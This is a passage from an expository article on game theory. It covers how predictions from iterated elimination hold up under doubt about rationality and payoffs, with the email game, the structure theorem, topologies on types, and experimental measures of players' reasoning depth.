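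Full confidence doesn't solve this problem. Dekel and Gul report Reny's result that, except in a rare class of games, rationality cannot be common certainty at every point where a player might have to move. A weaker assumption is that rationality is common certainty at the start and players allow for being surprised. Ben-Porath showed that this assumption leads to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure again in almost all games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Backward induction requires players to treat each unexpected move as a mistake with no bearing on later moves.

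To predict more, we have to say which belief a surprised player gives up. Catonini (2017), in *Rationalizability and Epistemic Priority Orderings*, illustrates this choice with a game in which Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public officer. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does, Bob can accept or report her. If he reports her, she gets −2 and he gets 0. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, which gives each of them 1, or confess to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3.

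Suppose Bob initially believes that Ann is rational and that she expects him to report a bribe. He therefore expects no bribe. If she offers one anyway, at least one of these beliefs must be wrong. If he decides that she is irrational, he may fear that she will confess, so he reports her. Ann is then right not to offer the bribe. If he decides instead that she never expected him to report her, he can still trust her to carry out the plan, so he accepts. Ann should then offer the bribe. Because the payoffs and initial beliefs are the same in both cases, knowing p is not enough to tell which prediction is correct.

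One common rule gives priority to rationality. A player strongly believes that her opponent is rational if she keeps believing it as long as his moves are consistent with it. Strong rationalizability applies this rule repeatedly, including to beliefs about beliefs. In the centipede game, leaving at her first move can be rational for Player 1 if she expects Player 2 to leave too. If Player 2 sees her leave, he must therefore still believe she is rational and expect her to take at her next move. He then takes before she can, and Player 1, who foresees this, takes at once. Strong belief justifies the answer that the second weak round could not, because it restricts what Player 2 may believe after seeing Player 1 leave, which p-belief does not.

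### What stays robust in dynamic games

Weak rationalizability requires only that players choose optimally at every point they might reach and that, at the start of the game, they have common belief in one another's rationality. After a surprise, they may believe anything consistent with what they have seen. In the centipede game, weak rationalizability rules out only "leave twice".

Penta proved in 2010 that if a strategy is not weakly rationalizable for a player with given beliefs about payoffs, it is also not weakly rationalizable for any player whose beliefs are close enough to these up to a high enough order, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*. An analyst who is slightly wrong about the players' beliefs about payoffs can therefore still rule the strategy out. The theorem still assumes common initial belief in rationality, so it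 covers errors about payoffs but not a p below 1.

Penta showed in 2012 that no narrower prediction is equally robust if players might have a rich enough variety of payoffs. Each weakly rationalizable strategy is then the only one left for some player with almost the same beliefs, so an analyst can't safely discard any of them. Wang asks what happens when the analyst can rule out some payoffs.

In one of Wang's examples, Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. If she enters, both choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. They get 3 each if they match. If they don't, Player 2 gets 0, and both players initially believe that Player 1 gets 0 too. Weak rationalizability then allows every strategy. What the analyst can add depends on which other payoffs are possible for Player 1:

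| Other payoffs possible for Player 1 after a mismatch | Narrowest robust prediction |
|---|---|
| 4 if she chose left, −4 if she chose right | she enters and both choose left |
| Those, or the same with left and right exchanged | every strategy remains possible |

In the first case, a Player 1 with the unusual payoffs always enters and chooses left. A Player 2 who expects to meet her chooses left, and an ordinary Player 1 who expects this from Player 2 also enters and chooses left. Slight changes in high-order beliefs can therefore lead to left but never to right. In the second case, they can lead to left, to right, or to Player 1 staying out.

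Wang also proves that strong rationalizability is a robust refinement of weak rationalizability, but it no longer narrows the prediction when the possible payoffs are rich enough. For example, in the centipede game, Player 2 expects Player 1 to take at her second move because no rational player with the payoffs in the table would leave twice. If she might have payoffs that make leaving twice worthwhile, he can see her leave, still believe she is rational, and expect her to leave again.

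## What if payoffs are uncertain too, or confidence fades at higher orders?

If players' doubts about payoffs and rationality are small enough, the strategies that elimination rules out stay ruled out. But when several strategies survive, a doubt about payoffs deep in the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs can rule out all but one, and any of them can be the one that remains. This still happens when players are only highly confident of each other's rationality, but not if their confidence fades to zero at higher orders of belief.

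### The email game

The best-known example is Rubinstein's email game from 1989. In the version that Germano and colleagues use, two players each decide whether to attack. A player who doesn't attack gets 0. A player who attacks gets θ if the other attacks too, and θ − 1 if not. The expected payoff from attacking is therefore θ minus the probability that the other player doesn't attack.

The number θ is equally likely to be −2/5 or 2/5. If it is −2/5, attacking always loses. If it is 2/5 and this is common knowledge, elimination removes nothing, because a player should attack if she is more than 60% sure that the other will. Both players would then prefer to attack together.

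Only Player 1 sees θ. If it is 2/5, her computer automatically emails Player 2. His computer replies, hers confirms the reply, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent and received, then chooses an action.

A player's type is a description of what she believes about the payoffs and about the other player's type. Here we can label each type by its number of messages:

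- Type −1 is Player 1 when θ is −2/5.
- Type 0 is Player 2 when he has received nothing.
- Type 1 is Player 1 when she has sent a message and had no reply.
- Type 2 is Player 2 when he has replied to one message and heard nothing more.

The pattern continues for higher types. Type 20, for example, knows that θ is 2/5, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through 20 orders.

In such a game, we run elimination separately for each type. An action survives for a type if it is a best reply to some belief that is consistent with that type's view of the payoffs and the other player's type. The belief must also assign probability only to actions not yet eliminated for the other player's type. This procedure is called interim correlated rationalizability, where "interim" means that players have learned their types but have not yet acted.

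Type −1 doesn't attack, because θ is −2/5. Type 0 has heard nothing, either because θ is −2/5, which had probability 1/2, or because θ is 2/5 and the first message got lost, which had probability 1/4. He therefore gives probability 2/3 to θ being −2/5. His expected value of θ is −2/15, so he expects to lose by attacking, whatever Player 1 does.

Type 1 knows that θ is 2/5, but she has received no reply. Either her message got lost or the reply did, and the first is twice as likely. She is therefore 2/3 sure that she faces type 0, who won't attack, so attacking is worth at most 2/5 − 2/3 = −4/15 to her. Type 2 is 2/3 sure that he faces type 1, who won't attack either. The same calculation applies to him and to every later type, so nobody attacks, however many messages get through.

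A more reliable connection doesn't help. If each message gets lost with probability e, each type from 1 upwards assigns probability 1/(2 − e) to facing the type one message below. That probability is always above 1/2, and anything above 2/5 rules out attacking. With e at 1%, the players usually exchange dozens of messages, and elimination still rules out attacking.

Rubinstein found this hard to believe of real people. In a passage that Germano and colleagues quote, he suggested that the formal analysis goes wrong because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

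### How any survivor can become the only one

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) describes a variant of the email game in which θ is 6/5 instead of −2/5 when no message is sent. Attacking is then dominant for type −1, and type 0 attacks too. Each later type is 2/3 sure of facing someone who attacks, so attacking is worth at least 2/5 − 1/3 = 1/15, and every type attacks.

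Type 20 in this game and type 20 in the original both know that θ = 2/5, know that the other player knows it, and so on through 20 orders of knowledge. An analyst who examined only those 20 orders could not distinguish the two types from each other or from a player for whom θ = 2/5 is common knowledge. But after elimination, one of the two types can only attack and the other can only not attack, while both actions survive for the player with common knowledge.

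Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the same thing happens in every finite game where payoffs are uncertain enough. Their richness condition is that each action of each player is strictly dominant under some payoffs that the players do not rule out in advance. For any type from a finite model, any action that survives elimination for that type, and any order of belief, there is another type with almost the same beliefs up to that order for whom only that action survives.

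The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a chain of players simpler than the email game. Suppose player A0 is certain that θ is 6/5, so she attacks. A1 is certain that θ is 2/5 and that he faces A0. He attacks because he expects her to. A2 is certain that θ is 2/5 and that she faces A1, and so on. A20 has the same first 20 orders of belief as someone for whom θ = 2/5 is common knowledge, but attacking is the only action that survives elimination for her. If the chain starts instead with a player who is certain that θ is −2/5, nobody in it attacks.

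In other games, an action may be a best reply only to a mixture of payoffs and opponents' actions. Weinstein and Yildiz replace each opponent's action in the mixture with a type for whom only that action survives, and keep the probabilities the same. This fixes the player's choice without changing her beliefs about payoffs. Each repetition moves the change in beliefs up one order. If the player's action ties with another, they first break the tie by slightly raising the probability she gives to payoffs that favour it.

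The theorem depends on what counts as a small change in beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz use the product topology, which treats two types as close if their beliefs are nearly the same up to some high order, even if they differ completely after that. They defend this choice by arguing that a researcher can observe only finitely many orders of belief, and that players themselves have probably formed only some of theirs.

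Some economists narrow down the survivors with a further rule, such as choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The theorem implies that no such rule is robust in this sense. If the rule selects attacking when it is common knowledge that θ = 2/5, then attacking is not even rationalizable for some type with nearly the same beliefs.

If only one action survives for a type, however, it is also the only survivor for every type with close enough beliefs. In the two-round game, TL remains the only prediction as long as the players' first two orders of beliefs about payoffs are close enough to the payoffs in the table, whatever they believe at higher orders. Column must be nearly sure of his own payoffs, and row must be nearly sure of her own payoffs and nearly sure that column is nearly sure of his.

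### The email game with constant doubt about rationality

Suppose that the players in the email game also doubt each other's rationality, with the same confidence p at every order. Types −1 and 0 still don't attack, because attacking loses whatever the other player does. Type 1 is 2/3 sure that she faces type 0, but he might now attack by mistake.

Germano and colleagues multiply p by 2/3 to find the probability that type 1's opponent doesn't attack. This exceeds 2/5 whenever p is above 0.6, and the chain then continues as before. But the multiplication assumes that type 1 doubts every type she might face equally. Their formal definition limits only her total doubt, so she may think that all the mistakes come from type 0. The probability that her opponent doesn't attack can then be as low as 2/3 − (1 − p), or p − 1/3. For this to exceed 2/5, p must be above 11/15, or about 0.733.

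At p = 0.7, for example, type 1 might see a 1/3 chance of facing a type 2 who attacks and a 30% chance of facing a type 0 who attacks by mistake. She is then about 63% sure that her opponent will attack, so she should attack too. Once type 1 may attack, every later type may as well.

When players' confidence in each other's rationality is above 11/15, no rational player attacks after any number of messages, because doubt does not compound from round to round. The required confidence rises as messages become more reliable, because each type is less sure of facing the type below, but it never exceeds 0.9.

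In the simpler chain, each player is certain which type she faces, so even less confidence is enough. p must be above 0.6 for the players who end up attacking and above 0.4 for those who end up not attacking. When p is above 0.6, a remote doubt about payoffs can therefore still make either action the only one that survives elimination.

Proposition 5 of Germano and colleagues extends this to other games, for actions that can be robustly selected. An action can be robustly selected if, for some types with nearly the same beliefs, it is the only one left even when players may give up a small amount ε of expected payoff. For any finite set of types, there is a confidence threshold below 1 above which every such action can still be made the only survivor. If the richness condition holds, this result covers every action that survives elimination by a positive margin.

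The proof uses their earlier result that players who are confident enough choose only ε-rationalizable strategies. So if a type has only one ε-rationalizable action, a confident enough player of that type can rationally choose only that action. In the email game, not attacking is the only ε-rationalizable action for any ε below 4/15, and payoffs lie between −7/5 and 7/5. The proof therefore requires p above 21/23, or about 0.91, which is much higher than the exact threshold of 0.733.

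### Confidence that fades

People may trust the early steps of a long argument more than the later ones. Germano and colleagues allow for this by replacing p with a sequence of numbers λₙ. A player must assign probability at least λₙ to her opponents choosing actions that survive the first n rounds. Ordinary elimination sets every λₙ to 1, and p-rationalizability sets every λₙ to p.

In the email game, ruling out an attack by type n takes n + 1 rounds and uses λₙ. If confidence never rises from one order to the next, type n must not attack when λₙ is above 11/15, and may attack when it is lower. Suppose confidence falls by the same percentage at each order, as it would if a player multiplied together her confidence in each link of the chain:

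| Confidence at order n | Last type who must not attack | First type with a message who may attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ⁿ | 2 | 3 |
| 0.95ⁿ | 6 | 7 |
| 0.99ⁿ | 30 | 31 |

This fits Rubinstein's intuition. After a couple of messages the players still shouldn't attack, but after enough of them attacking together is reasonable. Elimination doesn't imply that they will attack, since not attacking also remains possible.

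Proposition 6 shows that fading confidence has this effect in general. Suppose λₙ falls to zero without ever rising. If an action survives ordinary elimination for some type by a positive margin, it also survives for every type whose beliefs are close enough to that type's, even in the product topology. Doubts about payoffs that arise only at high enough orders of belief can therefore no longer eliminate the action.

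To prove this, Germano and colleagues choose a small probability x and find the order at which confidence falls to x. A result in *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010) implies that types whose beliefs match closely up to that order still have the action on their list after that many rounds. If a player of such a type gives probability 1 − x to opponents who make the action a good choice, and x to opponents who follow the elimination argument to the end, this belief is confident enough at every order. The action is still a best reply if x is small enough compared with the action's margin.

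When θ is 2/5, attacking gains 2/5 if the other player attacks and loses 3/5 if not, so x can be as high as 2/5. Once confidence has fallen that far, attacking survives elimination for every player who has no doubt about θ up to that order, whatever doubts arise at higher orders.

A player might be certain of the others' rationality through a million orders and have no confidence after that. Germano and colleagues note that this too is a small departure from common belief in rationality if closeness ignores very high orders. Both actions survive if confidence runs out before the doubt about payoffs begins, but if the doubt comes first, it can start a chain that removes one of them.

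### Small errors about payoffs

Carlsson and van Damme studied the same attack game in 1993, but gave each player a slightly inaccurate signal of θ instead of emails. Heifetz and Kets (2018) describe a version in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* where θ can be any number from −1 to 2 and each signal is wrong by at most a small amount e. If the signals were perfect, both actions would survive for any θ between 0 and 1. With any small error, only attacking survives for signals above 1/2, and only not attacking survives for signals below it.

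Players with signals below 0 never attack. A player with a slightly higher signal thinks the other player's signal is about equally likely to be above or below hers, so she is nearly 50% sure that he won't attack. This is enough to stop her from attacking too, and the same reasoning applies to higher and higher signals, up to 1/2. A similar argument runs downwards from 1.

Constant doubt about rationality leaves a middle range of signals where both actions survive elimination. With confidence p, a player can be sure only that the chance of the other not attacking is at least p − 1/2, so the upward argument stops at a signal of p − 1/2. The downward argument stops at 3/2 − p. At 90% confidence, only not attacking survives at signals below 0.4, only attacking survives above 0.6, and both survive in between.

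Fading confidence weakens the prediction more, particularly when the signals are accurate. Two signals can't differ by more than 2e, so each round of elimination moves the boundary by less than 2e. If e is 0.001, the upward argument needs more than 125 rounds to reach a signal of 0.25. If the signals are ten times more accurate, it needs more than 1,250. The prediction therefore depends on higher orders of belief when the players know more about θ.

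### Doubt about how far others reason

Heifetz and Kets consider players who may reason about each other's beliefs only to a limited depth. A player of depth 1 has beliefs about the payoffs but not about the other player's beliefs, and acts as if the other might do anything. A player of depth 2 thinks about what a depth-1 player believes, and so on. Standard models assume that everyone reasons without limit, that everyone believes this of everyone else, and so on without end. Heifetz and Kets relax only the assumption that this chain of beliefs never ends.

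In one of their examples, θ is either 2 or −1. Suppose everyone thinks the two values are equally likely, so θ averages 1/2. Attacking then gains 1/2 on average if the other player attacks and loses 1/2 if not. A depth-1 player may choose either action, because she may expect the other player to do either. A depth-2 player who expects to face a depth-1 player may therefore also choose either, and the same holds at every greater depth. A player who reasons without limit but believes that the other does not may also choose either action, as may a player who expects to face someone like that.

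We can repeat the last step as often as we like. So for any finite number of orders, both actions survive for some players who reason without limit and believe, through that many orders, that the others do too. Both also survive for every type whose beliefs are close enough to theirs. Weinstein and Yildiz's method needs a doubt about payoffs at a very high order, but these chains end with someone who has no beliefs at that order. Heifetz and Kets assume here that a researcher who examines enough orders can distinguish a player who has stopped reasoning from one who continues.

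They also show that in some models of this kind, every strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by switching) is robust. A researcher can then use a rule to choose between two such equilibria, and a remote doubt about payoffs won't overturn the choice. In the game with small errors, both actions can survive elimination for any signal between 0 and 1 if the errors are small enough. They note that Strzalecki found a similar result for the email game in 2014.

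Germano and colleagues reach much the same conclusion without limiting anyone's reasoning. If λₙ approaches zero but never reaches it, everyone can follow the argument to any length and believes that the others can too, but they lose confidence that the others will act on it. Germano and colleagues' Proposition 6 also covers every finite type once confidence fades, whereas Heifetz and Kets prove only that types with several robust actions exist.

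### Requiring beliefs to be close at every order

Another way to avoid the problem is to count two types as close only if their beliefs are close at every order. Chen and colleagues define the distance between two types as the largest difference between their beliefs at any order. If this distance is below δ and all payoffs lie between −M and M, every action that is rationalizable for one type is ε-rationalizable for the other, with ε = 4Mδ. So if δ is small enough, an action that survives by a clear margin for one type also survives for the other.

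Being close to common knowledge of θ in this sense means that θ is common p-belief for some p near 1. In the email game, θ = 2/5 is not common p-belief for any p above 1/3, however many messages arrive. Type 0 gives only probability 1/3 to θ being 2/5, type 1 gives only probability 1/3 to facing someone who has heard anything, and so on for higher types. If θ = 2/5 were common p-belief with p at least 7/9, attacking would survive elimination, because a player who expected everyone in the same position to attack could not lose on average by joining in.

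Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. If a sequence of types does not come close to a given finite type at every order, some game has an action that survives by a clear margin for the finite type but keeps being eliminated along the sequence. An analyst who wants predictions for all games therefore can't ignore high orders of belief.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, define closeness by behaviour instead. Two types are close if, in any given game, each action is about equally near to being rationalizable for both. In their version of the email game, even players willing to give up as much as half a point can't justify the risky action after any finite number of messages, although it is fully rationalizable under common knowledge. Under this definition, some types have several surviving actions, and so does every type close enough to them.

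These definitions compare players who already know their types. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) instead compares whole information structures before anyone has learned anything. Two structures are close if, with high probability, it is approximately common knowledge that the players' beliefs are close. This is the least demanding definition under which equilibrium outcomes change continuously in every game.

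The prior probabilities matter too. Both email games give θ = 2/5 a prior probability of only one half. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that if this probability had to be close to 1, as in Kajii and Morris's approach, a small change could still leave "not attack" as the only surviving action, but no small change could do the same for "attack".

The problem also depends on the players wanting to coordinate. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) compares information by its effect on the value of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. By this measure, the information in the email game does approach common knowledge as lost messages become rare.

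### Which predictions are fragile

When elimination removes a strategy from a finite game, rational players still won't choose it if p is slightly lower or if beliefs about payoffs change slightly. We can also combine the two kinds of doubt. Germano and colleagues prove that if a type can't rationally choose an action at given levels of confidence, neither can any type with close enough beliefs about payoffs.

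The prediction that several strategies remain possible holds up when players doubt each other's rationality, but slight doubt about payoffs can overturn it. In the coordination game between Ann and Bob, all four strategies survive at every p. But if payoffs are uncertain enough to meet the richness condition, Ann may be left with only up, or only down, even though her beliefs are almost the same as before. So an analyst can't conclude from the survival of both up and down that Ann might really choose either.

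Fading confidence mainly threatens predictions that take many rounds. In the three-round game, λ₁ must be above 67/83 for column to give up L, and λ₂ must be above 51/80 for row to give up M. BR is still the only prediction even if confidence falls to zero from the third order onwards. By contrast, the prediction that type 20 won't attack in the email game takes 21 rounds, so it requires confidence above 11/15 even at the twentieth order.

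## What do observed choices say about players' rationality and confidence?

Observed choices show how far people depart from the prediction, but often not why they do. If row chooses B in the two-round game, she may have made a mistake or have good reason to think that column will play R. Germano and Zuazo-Garin compute a score from how often people choose each strategy. Other researchers design games in which mistakes and doubts about the other player lead to different choices.

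### A score for observed play

The score is the largest p for which the observed frequencies are a p-rational outcome. To find it, we split the frequencies between the rational and irrational copies of each strategy in the doubled game, choosing the split that meets the constraints at the highest p.

For the two-round game, Germano and Zuazo-Garin use these frequencies:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
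| T | 0.791 | 0.066 |
| B | 0.132 | 0.011 |

R is always a mistake, and so is B if p is above the threshold of 0.635. The column player faces T 85.7% of the time whichever strategy he chooses, so he can be at most 85.7% sure that the row player is rational. The row player can be up to 92.3% sure that the column player is rational. The score is the lower of these two limits, which Germano and Zuazo-Garin round to 0.86. The players reached TL 79.1% of the time, which is less than the score but more than its square, 73.5%.

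These frequencies match 12 of 14 row players choosing T and 12 of 13 column players choosing L. With so few players, a 95% confidence interval for the share choosing T runs from about 57% to 98%, so the true score could be below the game's threshold.

### The three-round game

Germano and Zuazo-Garin report a score of 0.79 for the three-round game, but their frequencies give about 0.63:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R | Total |
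|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row plays M | 0.181 | 0.604 | 0.785 |
| Row plays B | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.215 |
| Total | 0.231 | 0.769 | 1 |

L is better for the column player only against T, which nobody played. With a common prior, every choice of L was therefore a mistake, so the column player was rational at most 76.9% of the time. The score can't be 0.79, because each player must be rational with probability at least p.

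Row's choices lower the limit further. M pays her 51 more than B against L and 29 less against R, so M is rational only if she faces R at most 51/29 times as often as L. She played M against L in 18.1% of games, so she could have rationally played M against R in at most 31.8% of games (18.1% × 51/29). Her choices of B can all be rational, and she played B against R in another 16.5% of games. Column played R in 76.9% of games, so when he played R, he could be at most 62.8% sure that row was rational ((0.318 + 0.165)/0.769).

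This division reaches the limit and meets all the other constraints:

| | L, irrational copy | R, rational copy |
|---|---|---|
| M, rational copy | 0.181 | 0.318 |
| M, irrational copy | 0 | 0.286 |
| B, rational copy | 0.050 | 0.165 |

The reported 0.79 is close to the share of row players who chose M, 78.5%. Both 0.79 and 0.63 are below the game's threshold of 0.807, so neither guarantees that players will choose BR. They chose it in only 16.5% of games.

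Even 0.63 is a generous score, because it is based on the assumption that some row players had information that made L more likely than usual. Nobody had such information in the experiment, since anonymous strangers chose separately. A row player who knew only the overall frequencies would expect about 51 from M and 61 from B. If we therefore count every M as a mistake, the score falls to 0.21.

### Scores in other games

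Germano and Zuazo-Garin also compute scores for professional football and several other experiments. Most of them agree with the frequencies they print:

| Game | Reported score | Score from the printed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty kicks | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Matching pennies | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Asymmetric matching pennies | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Inspection game, chimpanzees | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Inspection game, humans | 0.70 | 0.70 |
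| Kreps's game | about 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Two-round game | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Three-round game | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The penalty data come from European leagues between 1995 and 2000. Kickers shot left 40% of the time, and goalkeepers jumped right 58% of the time. At the scoring rates in the data, jumping left would save 21% of kicks and jumping right 20%, so goalkeepers jumped right slightly too often. To fit the data, we must count about 4% of their responses to left kicks as mistakes, which gives the score of 0.96. The score reflects how often players make mistakes, even when a mistake barely lowers their payoff.

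In Kreps's game, 68% of column players chose a strategy that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. It always pays 30, and it was their best reply to what row players did. The 26% who chose L could expect to lose 46, and they are the main reason the score is only about 0.7. Elimination removes no strategies in this game, so the score measures whether players chose well, not whether they followed an elimination argument.

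In the asymmetric version of matching pennies, row gets 320 instead of 80 at TL, and 96% of row players chose T. Column then does better with R, which 84% chose. The outcome was TR in a share 0.806 of all games. L is rational for column only if he faces B at least as often as T, so games at TL with a rational column can add at most 0.006. A row player who chose T could therefore be up to (0.806 + 0.006)/0.96, or about 85%, sure that column was rational. The other constraints allow this value too, so 0.80 is too low.

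The inspection game comes from an experiment by Martin and colleagues that compared chimpanzees with people. Human column players chose R 46% of the time, although L would have given them nearly three times the payoff on average. The chimpanzee row players mixed their choices in a way that gave column players almost the same payoff from L and R, which is why the chimpanzees score higher.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin argue that the score has the same meaning in every game, unlike the parameter λ in quantal response models, which depends on the units of the payoffs. But a given score is much easier to reach in some games than in others. Players who choose by coin toss would score 0.5 in the two-round game and 1 in ordinary matching pennies, where tossing a coin is the equilibrium. In the asymmetric version they would score about 0.57, not the 0.25 the article gives.

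### A low score can come from wrong expectations

The score also depends on the common-prior assumption. In the earlier coordination game, where the players always play BL, the score is 0 even if only their expectations are wrong.

Germano and Zuazo-Garin interpret the score as a lower bound when players are not assumed to share a common prior. A common prior rules out some explanations of the data, so dropping it can raise but not lower the largest p that fits. A score of 0.86 still means that at least 86% of each player's choices can be rational, but the true share may be higher. In the two-round game, the 14% of row players who chose B may all have been rational, because B is the best reply for anyone who thinks R is likely enough.

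The score does not estimate how confident players are. Suppose each player is only 70% sure that the other is rational, but they always play TL. Row's confidence is enough to make T her best reply, and column would choose L even with no confidence in row's rationality. They score 1, although neither is close to certain that the other is rational.

### How many rounds people follow

The data for the two-round and three-round games come from an experiment at the University of Arizona, reported in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000). Students played 18 different games against anonymous partners and learned no results until the end. Each student was then paid for one game drawn at random.

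The 45 students in the main group had to click on boxes to see the payoffs, one at a time. Another 27 could see all the payoffs throughout. A third group learned about dominance and equilibrium first, and earned money for identifying the equilibrium choice, whatever other students did. The table shows how often each group made that choice in games where players have two strategies, or three in the last row:

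| Rounds a player needs | Main group | Payoffs visible | Trained group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 86% | 93% | 100% |
| Two | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| Three | 11% | 22% | 88% |

The frequencies that Germano and Zuazo-Garin use match those of the group with visible payoffs. The main group followed elimination less often. If its rates of 61% for T and 86% for L held in the two-round game, the score would be 0.635, which is exactly the threshold at which the guarantee for TL disappears.

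The trained group shows that students can learn to follow three rounds of elimination. Because these students earned nothing from predicting other people, their choices don't show whether they would trust others to do the same. The group was also selected, since only 15 of 32 recruits passed the test on the material, and the figures leave out three who did not try to find equilibria.

Most students in the other groups chose M in the three-round game, which was sensible. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated that M was row's best reply to the actual choices of the two untrained groups combined. A student who understood the elimination argument but also knew how the others would play would therefore have chosen M instead of the predicted strategy.

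### Level-k reasoning

Many students seem to have used simpler rules. A level-1 player treats all of her opponent's strategies as equally likely and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 opponent, and so on. In the two-round game, a level-1 row player chooses B, which pays 68.5 on average, while T pays 58.5. A level-2 player chooses T because she expects a level-1 column player to choose L. In the three-round game, players of both levels choose M.

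From choices alone, Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimate that about half the main group were level-2 players, about a quarter were either level-1 players or players who aim for their highest possible payoff, and only about 4% followed the equilibrium rule. The boxes that players opened to see payoffs also help distinguish the two levels, because a level-1 player needs only her own payoffs while a level-2 player must also look at her opponent's. When the estimates take into account which boxes players opened, level 1 and level 2 each account for about 45% of the group.

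A level-2 player is certain that his opponent is rational, because he expects a level-1 opponent, who chooses the best reply to his belief even though he has not thought about what the other player wants. The level-2 player is therefore fully confident at the first order of belief and has no confidence at the second. A sequence of confidence levels that falls from 1 to 0 describes this pattern, but no single p does.

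In *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford studied 16 games that can be solved by iterated elimination. They found that most players understood the games and tried to maximise their payoffs, but many had oversimplified models of how others would decide.

### Ring games

The experiment in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) separates the orders of belief more directly. Four players form a ring. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the choice of the player before them, with Player 4 coming before Player 1. One action is best for Player 1 whatever Player 4 does.

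There are two versions of the game. Player 1's best action is a in the first and c in the second, while the other players' payoffs stay the same. Elimination then predicts that all four players will change their choices:

| Position | First game | Second game | Orders of belief in rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | a | c | none |
| Player 2 | a | b | one |
| Player 3 | b | a | two |
| Player 4 | a | c | three |

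Each person plays both games in all four positions. If a player changes her choice as predicted in the first two positions but not in the third or fourth, Kneeland infers that the player is rational and believes others are, but does not reason further. This inference assumes that her choice doesn't respond to payoff changes too far round the ring for her to think about.

Of the 116 participants in the data that Kneeland published with the article, 79 matched one of the predicted patterns exactly and another 30 came close. The classification gives these totals:

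| Highest order shown | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, at least | 109 | 94% |
| Also believe others are rational | 82 | 71% |
| Also believe others believe this | 51 | 44% |
| Also hold the third-order belief | 26 | 22% |

A quarter of the rational participants did not act as if they held the first order of belief, that others are rational. More than a third of those left dropped out at the second order, and about half of the rest at the third. Participants rarely failed to choose a dominant action, but they often did not rely on other people's reasoning.

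The payoffs show how much confidence Player 2 needs. Her payoffs are:

| Player 2's choice | Player 1 plays a | Player 1 plays b | Player 1 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| b | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

In the second game, a rational Player 1 chooses c. Player 2 then gets 18 from b and 16 from c. But if Player 1 mistakenly plays b, Player 2 gets only 2 from b and still gets 16 from c. She gains 2 by choosing b over c if Player 1 is rational and risks losing 14 if Player 1 is not, so b is sure to be better only if she is more than 87.5% confident that Player 1 is rational. A Player 2 who chooses c may therefore still be 80% sure that Player 1 is rational.

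Such caution was unnecessary in this group. As Player 1, 112 of the 116 participants chose the dominant action in the first game and 114 did in the second. Anyone who knew this would have chosen the predicted action as Player 2.

### Doubt or limited ability

Some people may stop after one or two steps because they find longer chains of reasoning too hard. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* notes that psychologists have found that people struggle with sentences such as "I think that you think that I think" beyond a certain length. Others may be able to continue but stop because they don't trust their opponents to be rational.

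*Bounded Reasoning* (Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland, 2016) uses the ring-game data to separate these explanations. Suppose Player 2 chooses a in the first game and c in the second. Elimination does not predict this pair of choices, but she has responded to a change in Player 1's payoffs alone, so she must have thought about how Player 1 would respond to those payoffs.

Her choices make sense if she is 80% sure that Player 1 is rational and thinks there is a 20% chance that he chooses the action that can pay 6 because 6 is his lucky number. In the first game, a pays her 17.6 on average and b pays 16.4. In the second, c pays 16 and b pays 14.8. Kneeland's method would class her as someone who does not believe others are rational. But a person who makes the same choice in both games may not have thought about Player 1 at all.

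Friedenberg and colleagues looked for the highest order of belief in rationality that fits each person's choices, and the lowest level of reasoning that could explain them. Of the people who showed at most one order of belief in rationality, 47% must have reasoned further. Of those who reasoned through at least four levels, 54% did not show the matching order of belief in rationality. The researchers' simulations of people who choose with random errors did not reproduce this pattern.

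These results suggest that many people's confidence in others is somewhere between 0 and 1. This matters when an analyst uses behaviour in one game to predict behaviour in another. Friedenberg and colleagues give this example, in which x can be any number below 10:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 10, 0 | 0, 5 |
| D | x, 0 | 10, 5 |

R is dominant for Bob. If Ann is certain that he is rational, she chooses D for every x, and if she is certain that he will mistakenly play L, she chooses U for every x. If she is certain of neither, her choice depends on x. Comparing her possible loss and gain shows that D is sure to be better only if her confidence that Bob is rational is above (10 − x)/(20 − x). This threshold is 50% when x is 0 and 90% when x is −80. Someone who is 80% confident that Bob is rational may therefore seem to trust him when x is 0 but not when x is −80.

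Choices can show that a player reasons further than her belief in others' rationality suggests, but they can't as easily show that she is unable to reason any further. Liu (2024) proves in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* that level-k behaviour can also come from players with no limit on their reasoning. A player who is sure that all her opponents are at lower levels has no reason to think any further, so she makes the same choice as someone who can't.

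The number of steps people seem to take may also depend on the game. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) argue that this can invalidate the usual classifications. They propose a new class of ring games and compare how the same people are classified in these games and in standard ones.

### Testing trust and asking about beliefs

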